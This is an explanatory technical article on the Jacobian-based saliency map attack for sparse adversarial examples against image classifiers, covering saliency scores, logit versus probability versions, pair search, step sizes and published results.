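# Jacobian saliency map attacks and greedy feature selection for sparse adversarial examples

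## Classifiers, gradients and changes to a few features

The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) makes a neural network misclassify an input by changing a few of the input's values. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues introduced it in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015), using a network that recognises handwritten digits, and other researchers later adapted it to malware detectors. The attack measures how strongly each input value affects each of the network's outputs, ranks the values by how much changing them would help produce a chosen wrong answer, changes the top-ranked ones, and repeats the process on the altered input. The search is greedy, meaning each step makes the change that scores best at that point, without planning ahead.

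### From features to probabilities

A classifier maps a list of numbers, called features, to a class. In a greyscale image, each feature is the brightness of one pixel, usually from 0 (black) to 1 (white). A colour pixel has three features, one each for red, green and blue. A malware detector's features may be yes/no properties of a program, coded as 1 or 0.

Neural-network classifiers usually do the job in two stages. The layers of the network turn the features into one raw score per class. These scores are the logits, and they can be any size, positive or negative. A last function, softmax, then turns the logits into probabilities, which lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. In the notation of Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, $Z(x)$ stands for the logits of an input $x$ and $F(x)$ for its probabilities:

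$$F(x)_i = \frac{e^{Z(x)_i}}{\sum_j e^{Z(x)_j}}$$

If three classes, A, B and C, have logits 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials of the logits are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11. Dividing each exponential by this sum gives probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The classifier predicts A because it has the highest probability, and also the highest logit, since softmax preserves the order of the logits.

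If A's logit falls from 2 to 0 and the other two logits stay the same, B's probability rises from 0.24 to 0.58. This happens because softmax makes each class's probability depend on all the logits. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) generated images typical of a given class by maximising its logit rather than its probability, because an optimiser can raise a probability simply by lowering the other classes' logits. The choice between the logits $Z$ and the probabilities $F$ also matters a good deal for JSMA.

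The attack also needs the derivative of each output with respect to each feature, which is the rate at which the output changes when that feature changes slightly and the others stay fixed. With 784 features and ten classes, there are 7,840 of these derivatives. The table of them is the Jacobian, which Papernot and colleagues call the forward derivative. Training a network involves similar calculations, but it differentiates an error measure with respect to the network's weights and then adjusts the weights. An attacker leaves the weights unchanged and differentiates with respect to the input.

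In the same paper, Papernot and colleagues use a toy network to show how this helps. They trained it to compute the logical AND of two inputs after rounding each to 0 or 1. Its output is 0.11 at (1, 0.37) and 0.95 at (1, 0.43). Both points round to (1, 0), so the correct output is 0 in both cases, but increasing the second input by 0.06 produces a confident mistake. The derivative with respect to the second input spikes around these two points and is small wherever either input is close to 0, so an attacker can use it to decide where to look for adversarial examples. But the derivative is local, so it may not predict the output after a feature moves all the way from black to white, which is the size of step that JSMA takes on digits.

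### Adversarial examples

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) gave the name "adversarial examples" to inputs deliberately altered slightly so that a network gets them wrong. The term usually implies that a person would still give the altered input its original label. The second AND point above is a small example.

In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses the wrong class in advance. For example, the attacker might want a 4 to be classified as a 9. In an untargeted attack, any wrong class counts as success. The original JSMA is targeted. Carlini and Wagner regard untargeted attacks as strictly less powerful, since an attacker can run a targeted attack against every wrong class and keep the result closest to the original image. The choice of target also affects how hard the attack is, so they report results for each attack with a random target,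 the easiest target for each image and the hardest. An average number of changed pixels is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the target was chosen.

An attacker with white-box access knows the network's architecture and weights, and so can compute its derivatives exactly. JSMA requires white-box access but not the training data. This assumption gives attackers less of an advantage than it seems to, because, as Carlini and Wagner point out, someone who can only query the network can train a substitute, attack the substitute, and use the resulting adversarial examples against the original.

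### Measuring the size of a change

"Slightly altered" needs a number, and three are in common use. $L_0$ counts how many features differ between the original and the altered input. $L_2$ is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the summed squared differences. $L_\infty$ is the largest single difference. Suppose a four-pixel grey image has the values 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.0, and two attackers alter it in different ways:

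| Altered image | $L_0$ | $L_2$ | $L_\infty$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3, 0.6, 0.9, 0.1 (every pixel up by 0.1) | 4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 0.2, 0.5, 0.8, 1.0 (one pixel from black to white) | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The second change is smaller than the first by $L_0$, but five times larger by $L_2$ and ten times larger by $L_\infty$. JSMA is an $L_0$ attack, designed to change few features regardless of how far each one moves. None of the three distances perfectly measures what people notice, and Carlini and Wagner decline to say which is best.

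Four image collections supply most of the published numbers:

- MNIST: handwritten digits from 0 to 9, as grey images of 28×28 pixels, so 784 features.
- CIFAR-10: small colour photographs in ten classes such as cats and lorries, 32×32 pixels with three channels, so 3,072 features.
- GTSRB, the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark: photographs of road signs in 43 classes. The originals vary in size, and researchers commonly rescale them to 32×32 colour pixels, again 3,072 features.
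- ImageNet: large colour photographs, 1,000 classes in the version that attack papers use. The Inception v3 network that Carlini and Wagner attacked takes 299×299 pixels with three channels, or 268,203 features.

$L_0$ is unambiguous on grey images, but there are two conventions for colour images. Carlini and Wagner count a pixel once if any of its three channels has changed. JSMA treats each channel as a separate feature, so a pixel whose red, green and blue values all change adds 3 to the count. Carlini and Wagner do not think an attacker who can alter one colour plane but not another is a meaningful threat, although they measure $L_0$ both ways when they compare their attack with JSMA.

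No fixed factor converts a count of changed channels into a count of changed pixels. Thirty changed channels in a CIFAR-10 image may lie in anywhere from 10 to 30 pixels. The percentages differ too, since thirty channels out of 3,072 is about 1%, while thirty pixels out of 1,024 is about 3%. When the count is used as a budget, the two conventions allow different attacks. A budget of ten pixels permits up to thirty channel changes, but only within the same ten pixels. *Sparse-RS* (2020), which presents a random-search attack, calls the two settings "not directly comparable" for this reason. Both conventions remain in use. *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (2025) offers element-wise and pixel-wise attacks as separate modes, while *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) gives its attacker a budget of $k$ pixels, each free to take any colour.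 A table should not list colour-image figures for JSMA in the same column as those for a pixel-counting attack unless one set has been recounted.

### Why attackers choose greedily

With these pieces the attacker's problem fits on one line. Given an input $x$ with $n$ features and a target class $t$, find the change $\delta$ that solves

$$\min_{\delta}\ \|\delta\|_0 \quad \text{such that} \quad \arg\max_i F(x+\delta)_i = t, \qquad x+\delta \in [0,1]^n$$

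The goal is to change as few features as possible while making the classifier output $t$ and keeping every feature within its allowed range. Szegedy and colleagues had posed the same problem with $L_2$ instead of $L_0$. Papernot and colleagues stated it without specifying the distance.

An attacker could try every set of pixels, smallest sets first, but the number of sets soon becomes too large. An MNIST image has 784 single pixels, 306,936 pairs and about 80 million triples, which a computer could check. At a billion classifications a second, the 2.4 trillion or so sets of five would take about 40 minutes, and the roughly $2.3 \times 10^{22}$ sets of ten would take about 720,000 years. Successful attacks in the original JSMA experiments changed 32 pixels on average, and 784 pixels contain about $8 \times 10^{56}$ sets of that size. These figures assume that the attacker tries only one new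 value per pixel.

*Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) describes the search for a smallest change as NP-hard for non-trivial classifiers, which means that no known algorithm solves every case exactly in a reasonable time as the problem grows. *SparseFool* (2018) also describes the problem as NP-hard when the change is measured by $L_0$. Ordinary gradient descent does not work on $L_0$ either, because the number of changed features jumps from one whole number to the next and has no useful slope.

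A greedy attacker scores all 784 pixels, changes the best one, then repeats the process with the remaining pixels. Thirty-two rounds require 24,592 scores. JSMA scores pixels in pairs, which requires more scores but still saves work over exhaustive search in the same way. The attacker computes the scores from the Jacobian, so it does not have to run the network once for each candidate.

If the gap between two classes were a weighted sum of the features, a greedy search would find the minimum number of changes. It would calculate how much each feature can contribute, sort the features by that amount, and change them from the top until the gap closed. In real networks features interact, so a greedy search can change more features than necessary. Suppose the target class trails by 6 points. Changing pixel A gains 3 and changing B or C alone gains 2, but changing B and C together gains 6. A greedy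 search changes A first and then needs both B and C, so it makes three changes when B and C alone would have closed the gap.

The number of changed features that an attack reports is an upper bound on the true minimum, and how tight the bound is depends on the search. *A modified exact penalty approach for general constrained $\ell_0$-sparse optimization problems* (2025) applies three approximate solvers to the same network and the same 100 MNIST images, and they change about 11, 17 and 29 pixels on average. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* treats every pixel-counting attack as a local search over which pixels to change and what values to give them. JSMA, an early example, uses the Jacobian to choose the pixels and hardly has to choose values, since on digits it moves each chosen pixel straight to the end of its range.

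### Where the attack came from

The first attacks on deep networks spread their changes over the whole image. Szegedy and colleagues used a general-purpose optimiser to search for the nearest image, in $L_2$, that a network would assign to a chosen class. With changes that were hard to see, they got a well-known image network to label assorted photographs as ostriches. A year later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, reduced the work to a single gradient calculation. Their fast gradient sign method moves every pixel by the same small amount $\epsilon$, in whichever direction increases the network's error. They explained that it works because many small effects add up. If a score is a weighted sum of 784 pixels and the weights average 0.1 in size, then moving one pixel by 0.1 shifts the score by about 0.01, while moving all of them,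 each in the helpful direction, shifts it by about 7.8. With $\epsilon = 0.25$, a shallow softmax classifier got 99.9% of the altered MNIST test images wrong. Because the method moves every pixel, the change is about as large as possible in $L_0$, even though it is modest in $L_\infty$.

JSMA also builds on saliency maps, which Simonyan and colleagues proposed in December 2013 to show which parts of a picture a network's answer depends on. They took the derivative of one class score with respect to every pixel and displayed the magnitudes as an image. This takes one backward pass through the network, and the bright regions tend to lie on the object. They also noted that a pixel with a large derivative needs little change to affect the score a lot, which is useful to an attacker. Papernot and colleagues applied this idea to attacks in a paper posted on 24 November 2015. Their adversarial saliency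 map keeps the sign of each derivative and includes the effect on all the other classes. One reason they gave for making few changes was that they believed it would make attacks much easier on inputs such as malware, which are harder to alter than images. This was still a conjecture, since all their attacks on real data used handwritten digits, but the reasoning is plausible. An attacker can brighten a pixel by 1%, whereas a program either contains a given function call or does not, and every extra edit is another chance to break it.

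## How the saliency map scores a feature

To score a feature, JSMA combines that feature's entries in the Jacobian into one number for the chosen target class.

### The Jacobian, entry by entry

For a network with $n$ features and $K$ classes, the Jacobian has $n$ rows and $K$ columns. The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is

$$\frac{\partial F_j(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

Each row of the Jacobian corresponds to a feature and each column to a class. An entry of 2 in row $i$ and column $j$ means that raising feature $i$ by 0.01 raises the output for class $j$ by about 0.02. The entries depend on the input $x$, so the attacker has to recompute them after changing it.

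The AND network described earlier has two inputs and one output, so its Jacobian has only two entries. Its output rises from 0.11 at (1, 0.37) to 0.95 at (1, 0.43), so the derivative with respect to the second input averages 0.84 / 0.06 = 14 over that stretch. The chain rule shows where such a steep slope comes from. The network has two hidden neurons, $h_1$ and $h_2$, and every neuron applies the sigmoid function $\varphi(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ to a weighted sum of its inputs. The second input reaches the output by two routes, one through each hidden neuron, and the derivative adds them up:

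$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_2} = \varphi'(z_o)\left[w_{31}\,\varphi'(z_{h_1})\,w_{12} + w_{32}\,\varphi'(z_{h_2})\,w_{22}\right]$$

Here $z_o$, $z_{h_1}$ and $z_{h_2}$ are the weighted sums entering the output neuron and the two hidden neurons. The weights $w_{12}$ and $w_{22}$ connect the second input to the hidden neurons, and $w_{31}$ and $w_{32}$ connect the hidden neurons to the output. The factor $\varphi'(z_o)$ equals $F(1-F)$, which is 0.098 at the first point, 0.25 where the output passes 0.5, and 0.048 at the second point. This is one reason the derivative spikes between the two points. A sigmoid's slope never exceeds 1/4, so an average slope of 14 also requires large weights. If we multiply the weights along each of the two routes, the absolute values of the two products must sum to at least 224.

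Papernot and colleagues extend this calculation to any number of layers by working forward from the input. If $H_k$ is the list of outputs of layer $k$, with weights $W_k$, biases $b_k$ and activation function $f_k$, then

$$\frac{\partial H_k}{\partial x_i} = f_k'\left(W_k H_{k-1} + b_k\right) \odot \left(W_k\,\frac{\partial H_{k-1}}{\partial x_i}\right)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The attacker starts with a list that has a 1 for feature $i$ and a 0 for every other feature, carries it through each layer in turn, and ends with the derivatives of all $K$ outputs with respect to that feature. The method requires a network without loops and with differentiable activation functions. Ordinary training already requires differentiable activations, so that condition excludes very little.

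A forward sweep fills one row of the table, so a 28×28 digit needs 784 sweeps, or a single sweep that carries all 784 lists at once. Attack software usually works backward instead, which gives the same 7,840 numbers. A backward pass fills one column with the derivatives of one class output with respect to every feature, so ten digits need only ten passes. The JSMA code in adversarial-attacks-pytorch, an open-source attack library, loops over the classes this way. A reply in *Jacobian Based Saliency Map implementation*, a thread on the PyTorch forum, does the same for MNIST in a few lines. Its code resets the stored gradient to zero after each pass, because PyTorch would otherwise add each class's derivatives to those of the classes before it.

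The score uses only the target's derivative and the sum of the other classes' derivatives. The derivative of a sum is the sum of the derivatives, so two backward passes are enough however many classes there are, one from the target's output and one from the total of the other outputs. *FastJSMA* (2025) also replaces the full Jacobian with two gradients, one for exciting the target class and one for suppressing the others.

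### Turning two derivatives into a score

Let $Y_j$ stand for the output of class $j$, which may be a logit or a probability. For a target class $t$, each feature $i$ has two relevant quantities:

$$a_i = \frac{\partial Y_t}{\partial x_i}, \qquad b_i = \sum_{j \neq t} \frac{\partial Y_j}{\partial x_i}$$

The quantity $a_i$ is the effect on the target and $b_i$ is the combined effect on all the other classes. An attacker who plans to increase features uses this adversarial saliency map:

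$$S^+_i = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } a_i < 0 \text{ or } b_i > 0 \\ a_i\,|b_i| & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A feature scores zero if $a_i$ is negative, because increasing it lowers the target's output, or if $b_i$ is positive, because increasing it raises the other classes' total. Every other feature scores $a_i|b_i|$, the product of the sizes of the two effects. Without the sign conditions, multiplying the sizes would give a feature with $a_i = -5$ and $b_i = 5$ a score of 25, even though increasing it would lower the target's output and raise the other classes' total.

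The score multiplies a feature's effect on the target by its effect on the other classes' total, so a feature must both raise the target and lower that total to score above zero. A feature that raises the target by 10 and leaves the total unchanged scores 0, while one that raises the target by 1 and lowers the total by 1 scores 1. Papernot and colleagues describe the score more loosely, as high when a feature raises the target, lowers the other classes significantly, or both.

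An attacker can also decrease features, for example by turning white pixels black. This reverses the effect of every derivative, so the decreasing map reverses both conditions:

$$S^-_i = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } a_i > 0 \text{ or } b_i < 0 \\ |a_i|\,b_i & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A feature with $a_i = -2$ and $b_i = 3$ scores zero on the increasing map and 6 on the decreasing map, since lowering it raises the target's output and lowers the other classes' total. No feature can score above zero on both maps, but a feature scores zero on both whenever changing it moves the target's output and the other classes' total in the same direction.

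This invented example of the increasing map uses the three-class classifier from the previous section, with logits of 2, 1 and 0 for classes A, B and C. The attacker wants the classifier to output B instead of A. The table gives the logit derivatives for five features.

| Feature | A (current class) | B (target) | C | A and C together | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | +3 | +1 | −1 | 3 |
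| 2 | −1 | +1 | −3 | −4 | 4 |
| 3 | +1 | +4 | +1 | +2 | 0 |
| 4 | −3 | −1 | −1 | −4 | 0 |
| 5 | +3 | +1 | −5 | −2 | 2 |

Feature 3 scores zero because it raises A and C, even though it raises B faster than either. Feature 4 scores zero because it lowers B, even though it lowers A faster. Papernot and colleagues found that very few single pixels meet both conditions, so their attack on digits scores pixels in pairs.

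### Logits or probabilities

Papernot and colleagues define the map with the probabilities $F$, but their implementation differentiates the logits. They explain that softmax produces extreme derivatives, which make the saliency map less accurate. They report better results with the logits but give no figures for the comparison.

This mismatch between definition and implementation may have contributed to some confusion about who introduced which version. Wiyatno and Xu (2018), in *Maximal Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack*, write the original attack with probabilities and credit the logit version to Carlini and Wagner. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) describes the original as using logits and credits the switch to probabilities to Carlini and Wagner. The original paper shows that the attack used logits. Carlini and Wagner add that Papernot's group switched to probabilities when it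 tested the attack on defensive distillation, which they confirmed with the group. The names "logit version" and "probability version" are clearer than the abbreviations. Carlini and Wagner call the probability version "JSMA-F", but in Wiyatno and Xu's notation the minus sign means that the attack decreases features.

To see where the extreme derivatives come from, it helps to write the probability derivative in terms of the logits. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, derive it for a softmax with an adjustable temperature. At the ordinary temperature of 1, their result becomes

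$$\frac{\partial F_t}{\partial x_i} = F_t \sum_{k} F_k \left( \frac{\partial Z_t}{\partial x_i} - \frac{\partial Z_k}{\partial x_i} \right)$$

Each bracket is the rate at which the target's logit gains on that of class $k$. The sum averages these rates, weighted by each class's current probability, and the factor $F_t$ scales the result by the target's probability. In the original JSMA paper's sample outputs for three test digits, every wrong class has a probability below $10^{-6}$. If the target's probability rises from that level to 0.5, tied with the current class, the derivative grows more than 250,000-fold, even if the logit derivatives stay the same.

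That growth is less of a problem for the ranking than it appears. At any one step $F_t$ is the same for every feature, so it scales all the probability derivatives equally and leaves their order unchanged. Dividing by $F_t$ gives the derivative of $\log F_t$, which Combey, Loison and colleagues (2020), in *Probabilistic Jacobian-based Saliency Maps Attacks*, write as

$$\frac{\partial \log F_t}{\partial x_i} = (1 - F_t)\frac{\partial Z_t}{\partial x_i} - \sum_{k \neq t} F_k \frac{\partial Z_k}{\partial x_i}$$

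This score ranks features exactly as the probability derivative does, but without the tiny multiplying factor. Small derivatives become a serious problem when a computer rounds them to zero, as happens on distilled networks.

### On probabilities, the score is a square

Probabilities always add up to 1, so their derivatives with respect to any feature add up to 0. Whatever the target gains, the other classes together lose:

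$$\sum_{j \neq t} \frac{\partial F_j}{\partial x_i} = -\frac{\partial F_t}{\partial x_i}$$

In the notation of the maps, $b_i = -a_i$. If $a_i$ is negative then $b_i$ is positive, so a feature that fails one condition fails the other too. For all remaining features, the score is

$$S^+_i = a_i\,|{-a_i}| = \left(\frac{\partial F_t}{\partial x_i}\right)^2$$

The probability version scores a feature by squaring the derivative of the target's probability. Squaring positive numbers doesn't change their order, so this version picks the feature with the largest positive derivative. The attacker could find the same feature with one backward pass, without computing derivatives for the other classes. The decreasing map likewise picks the feature with the most negative derivative. Every feature with a nonzero derivative has a positive score on exactly one of the two maps.

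The AND network is the simplest case. If its output is the probability of "true", the probability of "false" is one minus that output. So where the probability of "true" has a slope of 14, the probability of "false" has a slope of −14, and the score is 14 × |−14| = 196.

The two parts of the score therefore provide separate information only when they are computed from logits. Papernot and colleagues justify the sign conditions on the grounds that logits do not sum to 1, so raising the target's logit does not necessarily lower the others. Wiyatno and Xu write the maps with probabilities but still say that the condition on the other classes is often the reason a single feature scores zero. Because probabilities sum to 1, however, in exact arithmetic that condition can never exclude a feature that meets the target condition.

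In *Some question about computing the adversarial saliency map in JSMA attack*, a GitHub discussion of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, one commenter suspects that the library's JSMA leaves out the derivatives of the non-target classes. This omission would not change which single feature ranks first if the library's classifier outputs probabilities, but it would produce a different attack if the classifier outputs logits.

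For the five features in the example, the two versions give quite different rankings:

| Feature | Rate at which B's logit gains on A's | Logit score | Derivative of B's probability | Probability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +5 | 3 | +0.86 | 0.74 |
| 2 | +2 | 4 | +0.41 | 0.17 |
| 3 | +3 | 0 | +0.55 | 0.31 |
| 4 | +2 | 0 | +0.33 | 0.11 |
| 5 | −2 | 2 | −0.19 | 0 |

The logit version chooses feature 2, even though feature 1 closes the gap between B and A two and a half times as fast. It also gives feature 5 a positive score, although increasing that feature makes B less probable. Combey and colleagues point out that the original conditions do not guarantee that the target's probability will rise when they are applied to logits.

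### Equal weight for every rival

Feature 2 scores highest on logits because it lowers C's logit by 3. But C is already in last place with a probability of 0.09, and A is the class that B has to overtake. The sum $b_i$ weights changes in C's and A's logits equally. Feature 5 benefits even more from this, because its large effect on C's logit offsets its increase to A's in the sum.

Carlini and Wagner show this weakness with a more extreme case. If one class has a logit of −100 and another has a logit of 10, raising the −100 to −90 leaves that class's probability practically at zero, while lowering the 10 to 0 can change the output dramatically. The logit score treats the two changes as equally large. So if a pixel would raise the target's logit by 10 and the least likely class's logit by 15, with the rest unchanged, the pixel scores zero and the attack does not select it. Carlini and Wagner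 find it somewhat surprising that the logit version works even on ordinary networks.

Combey and colleagues make a similar argument starting from the probabilities. Their example is an input with probabilities of 0.5, 0.49 and 0.01 for the first three classes and zero for the rest, with the second class as the target. With ten classes, seven of the nine derivatives in $b_i$ belong to classes whose probabilities are already zero and cannot fall. Of the other two rivals, the leading class can fall by up to 0.5 and the third class by only 0.01, yet their derivatives have the same weight. To correct this, they multiply each rival's derivative by its probability. The problem could grow with the number of classes, since the leading rival supplies one of nine terms on digits but one of 999 on ImageNet.

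Another problem with the logit score is that it can change when the probabilities do not. This can happen when the same amount is added to every logit, if that amount varies from one input to another. Suppose the classifier in the example subtracted the average of its three logits from each of them before applying softmax. Its predictions would stay the same, but feature 1 would now score 5.4 and features 2 and 3 would score 4 each, so feature 1 would move to the top and feature 3 would no longer score zero.

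These arguments favour probabilities on an ordinary network, but the published comparisons only partly support them. The table shows the average number of changes each version needed when it increased features in pairs. Wiyatno and Xu's figures here come from networks retrained on soft labels at a temperature of 1, which provides no defence.

| Source | Choice of target | MNIST, logits | MNIST, probabilities | CIFAR-10, logits | CIFAR-10, probabilities |
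|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner | easiest | 20 | 17 | 20 | 25 |
| Carlini and Wagner | random | 56 | 45 | 58 | 110 |
| Carlini and Wagner | hardest | 180 | 100 | 150 | 240 |
| Wiyatno and Xu | easiest | 52.0 | 17.9 | 42.2 | 15.5 |

On MNIST the probability version needs fewer changes in every row. On CIFAR-10 the two papers' results conflict. Carlini and Wagner's probability version needs more changes than their logit version for every choice of target, while Wiyatno and Xu's needs little more than a third as many as their logit version. Wiyatno and Xu attack only images that the network classified correctly, whereas Carlini and Wagner attack the first 1,000 test images. Carlini and Wagner's network is about 80% accurate, so roughly a fifth of their images need no change when the attacker may pick the easiest target. This lowers the averages for both versions, so it cannot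 explain why the order reverses.

Carlini and Wagner's result may have occurred because the probability version concentrates on lowering whichever class is currently winning. Another class may then take its place, whereas the logit version pushes against all the competing classes from the start. Neither set of averages can test this explanation, and it remains unclear which output works better on colour images.

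## How the attack chooses pairs and changes them

JSMA scores the pixels of a digit in pairs because very few single pixels meet both conditions of the saliency map, and a search that scores pixels one at a time has nothing to choose when every remaining pixel fails. If the signs of a pixel's effects on the target and on the other classes' total were independent coin flips, about a quarter of the pixels would pass, or 196 of the 784. That so few pass suggests that the two effects usually have the same sign. This is plausible for logits, since a brighter pixel can raise several of them at once. For example, a stroke that makes an image look more like a 9 may also make it look more like a 4 or a 7.

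### Scoring two features together

The digit attack adds up the derivatives of two features and applies the conditions to the sums. With $a_i$ and $b_i$ as in the single-feature score, a pair $(p, q)$ has

$$\alpha_{pq} = a_p + a_q, \qquad \beta_{pq} = b_p + b_q$$

and its score is $-\alpha_{pq}\,\beta_{pq}$ if $\alpha_{pq} > 0$ and $\beta_{pq} < 0$, and zero otherwise. The decreasing attack reverses both inequalities.

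Papernot and colleagues give an example with two pixels. The first has a target derivative of 5, but it also raises the other classes' total, with a derivative of 0.1. The second lowers that total, with a derivative of −6, but its target derivative is −0.5. Each pixel scores zero alone. Their derivatives sum to 4.5 for the target and −5.9 for the other classes, so the pair scores 4.5 × 5.9 = 26.55.

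Two features that each fail alone can pass as a pair only if the first raises both the target class's output and the other classes' total, and the second lowers both. The first must also have the larger effect on the target, and the second must have the larger effect on the other classes' total.

A high pair score doesn't mean that both pixels are worth changing. This pair scores 26.55 however the second pixel's −6 is divided among the nine rival classes. If it is spread evenly, each rival loses 0.67 while the target loses 0.5, so the second pixel improves the target by only 0.17 relative to each rival. The first pixel improves it by 4.99 relative to each rival and would do nearly as well alone. If the whole −6 falls on the leading class, the second pixel improves the target by 5.5 relative to that class, which is more than the first pixel does.

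Pair search also can't detect features that work unusually well in combination, because it adds derivatives that each describe a change to one feature alone. In the earlier example, changing pixels B and C together gains 6 points. If the derivatives reflect the pixels' separate effects, the attack would estimate a gain of only 4 points for B and C, and 5 for A and B.

Papernot and colleagues note that an attacker could score larger groups of features, but this would take more computation. Even with pairs, the number of candidates grows with the square of the number of features, which *FastJSMA* identifies as a barrier to using the attack on large images. Combey and colleagues found that pairs gave better results than single features in their version of the attack, although each step took more computation.

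The original paper's general algorithm for JSMA changes one feature per round, while its algorithm for digits changes two. Descriptions of the attack don't always specify the version. Carlini and Wagner, for example, introduce it as modifying pixels one at a time but then give a formula that scores pairs.

### The loop

The full attack on an image, in its increasing form, runs as follows:

1. Copy the original image and put all its features in a search set.
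2. Classify the copy. Stop if the classifier outputs the target class, if the budget has run out, or if fewer than two features remain in the search set.
3. Compute the Jacobian at the copy's current values.
4. Score every pair in the search set and select the pair with the highest score.
5. Add a fixed amount $\theta$ to both features, limiting each to its maximum of 1.
6. Remove any changed feature that has reached the end of its range from the search set, then return to step 2.

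The requirement for two remaining features comes from the pseudocode in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019). The original algorithm stops when the search set is empty, which doesn't cover the case where one feature is left without a partner.

On digits, $\theta$ is 1, so each round turns two pixels fully white and removes both from the search set. The first round has 306,936 pairs to score and the second has 305,371. The attacker recomputes the Jacobian each round, so earlier changes influence later choices, but the attack never reverses a change. Papernot and colleagues call this a "best-first heuristic search without backtracking". A pixel changed in the first round stays white and counts towards $L_0$ even if later changes make it unnecessary.

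The original pseudocode doesn't specify what happens when no pair meets both conditions. Wiyatno and Xu stop the attack at that point. CleverHans, an open-source attack library whose JSMA code Combey and colleagues used, doesn't check for this case. When all the scores are zero, its code still selects a pair as the highest-scoring one and changes it. This can add changes that have no basis in the saliency map, so two implementations may report different pixel counts for the same failed attack.

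CleverHans also excludes features that are already at their maximum from the initial search set, whereas the original algorithm starts with every pixel, including those in the white strokes of the digit. Selecting one of those pixels wastes one of the round's two changes, since the pixel can't get any brighter.

The library has a more serious problem with decreasing attacks. Its documentation allows a negative $\theta$, and the code then correctly selects a pair from the decreasing map. But it changes the features by subtracting $\theta$, which raises them because $\theta$ is negative. With $\theta = -1$, the published code brightens the pixels it selected for darkening. It also applies no upper limit in this mode, so a white pixel would go from 1 to 2.

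### Budget and step size

The attacker sets the budget as a maximum distortion $\Upsilon$, the largest percentage of features that the attack may change. For a digit, with two pixels per round, the maximum number of rounds is

$$\left\lfloor \frac{784 \cdot \Upsilon}{2 \cdot 100} \right\rfloor$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. Papernot and colleagues used $\Upsilon = 14.5$ in their large experiments, which allows 56 rounds and therefore 112 pixels. Since 112 pixels are 14.29% of the image, the rounding probably explains why their paper gives the limit as 14.5% in some places and 14.29% in others. CleverHans expresses the budget as a fraction called gamma, with a default of 1. At that setting the attack may run for 392 rounds on a digit, enough to change every pixel.

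The step size $\theta$ determines how far each selected feature moves. Papernot and colleagues set it to 1 because they found that smaller steps changed more pixels. One likely reason is that the score gives no preference to pixels the attack has already changed. Moving a pixel from 0 to 0.1 adds one to $L_0$, but moving it again to 0.2 adds nothing. With small steps, an attacker trying to minimise $L_0$ should prefer pixels that have already moved, but JSMA will choose a new pixel whenever it scores even slightly higher.

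Smaller steps can still make the altered image closer to the original in $L_2$. Wiyatno and Xu tested this on an untargeted version of JSMA that can both raise and lower features:

| Images | Changed features, $\theta = 1$ | Changed features, $\theta = 0.1$ | $L_2$, $\theta = 1$ | $L_2$, $\theta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 14.9 | 31.5 | 3.04 | 1.71 |
| CIFAR-10 | 17.4 | 23.3 | 2.16 | 0.54 |

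The runs with $\theta = 0.1$ also limited each feature's total change to 0.5 from its original value. The success rate on MNIST fell from 100% to 98.2%, but the comparison can't separate the effect of the smaller steps from the effect of this limit.

The effect of a small $\theta$ also depends on the implementation. In the original algorithm, a pixel stays in the search set until it reaches 0 or 1, so a black pixel can receive ten steps of 0.1. CleverHans removes both pixels after one step, whatever the step size, so with $\theta = 0.1$ no pixel moves by more than 0.1, and the attack is much weaker than the original at the same parameter value.

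The budget also needs adjusting, because 56 rounds with $\theta = 0.1$ can raise the total brightness by at most 11.2, compared with 112 when $\theta = 1$. Wiyatno and colleagues give a formula that includes the step size, but as printed it divides the number of rounds by $\lceil 1/\theta \rceil$. For $\Upsilon = 14.5$ and $\theta = 0.1$, it allows only five rounds. Turning 112 black pixels white in steps of 0.1 would take 560 rounds, so the factor appears to belong in the numerator.

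Even with $\theta = 1$, features don't all move the same distance. A black pixel can rise by 1, but a light grey pixel at 0.9 can rise by only 0.1. If the slope of the target's logit is 1 for the black pixel and 5 for the grey one, saturating the black pixel raises the logit by about 1, while saturating the grey one raises it by about 0.5. The score uses only the slopes, so it is higher for the grey pixel if both pixels affect the other classes equally. One of Combey and colleagues' variants corrects this by multiplying each slope by the distance the feature can still move.

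### An example with four features

The score and the pairing can each waste changes, as a small invented classifier shows. The current class A has a logit of 3, the target class T has a logit of 1, and a third class C has a logit of 0. Four features start at 0, and the attacker can set each to 1. Because the logits are linear, the derivatives predict the effect of every change exactly, so any wasted change must come from how the attack selects features.

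T has to gain more than 2 on A to win. For each feature, the table gives its effect on the logits, its single-feature score and how much T gains on A.

| Feature | A | T | C | A and C together | Score | T's gain on A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f1 | −0.9 | +0.9 | 0 | −0.9 | 0.81 | 1.8 |
| f2 | −0.5 | +2.0 | +0.6 | +0.1 | 0 | 2.5 |
| f3 | −1.5 | −0.2 | −0.5 | −2.0 | 0 | 1.3 |
| f4 | −0.1 | +0.5 | −2.4 | −2.5 | 1.25 | 0.6 |

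The single-feature search rejects f2 because it raises the total of A and C, and f3 because it lowers T. It chooses f4 first, which brings A to 2.9 and T to 1.5. It then chooses f1, which brings A to 2.0 and T to 2.4, and the attack succeeds with two changes.

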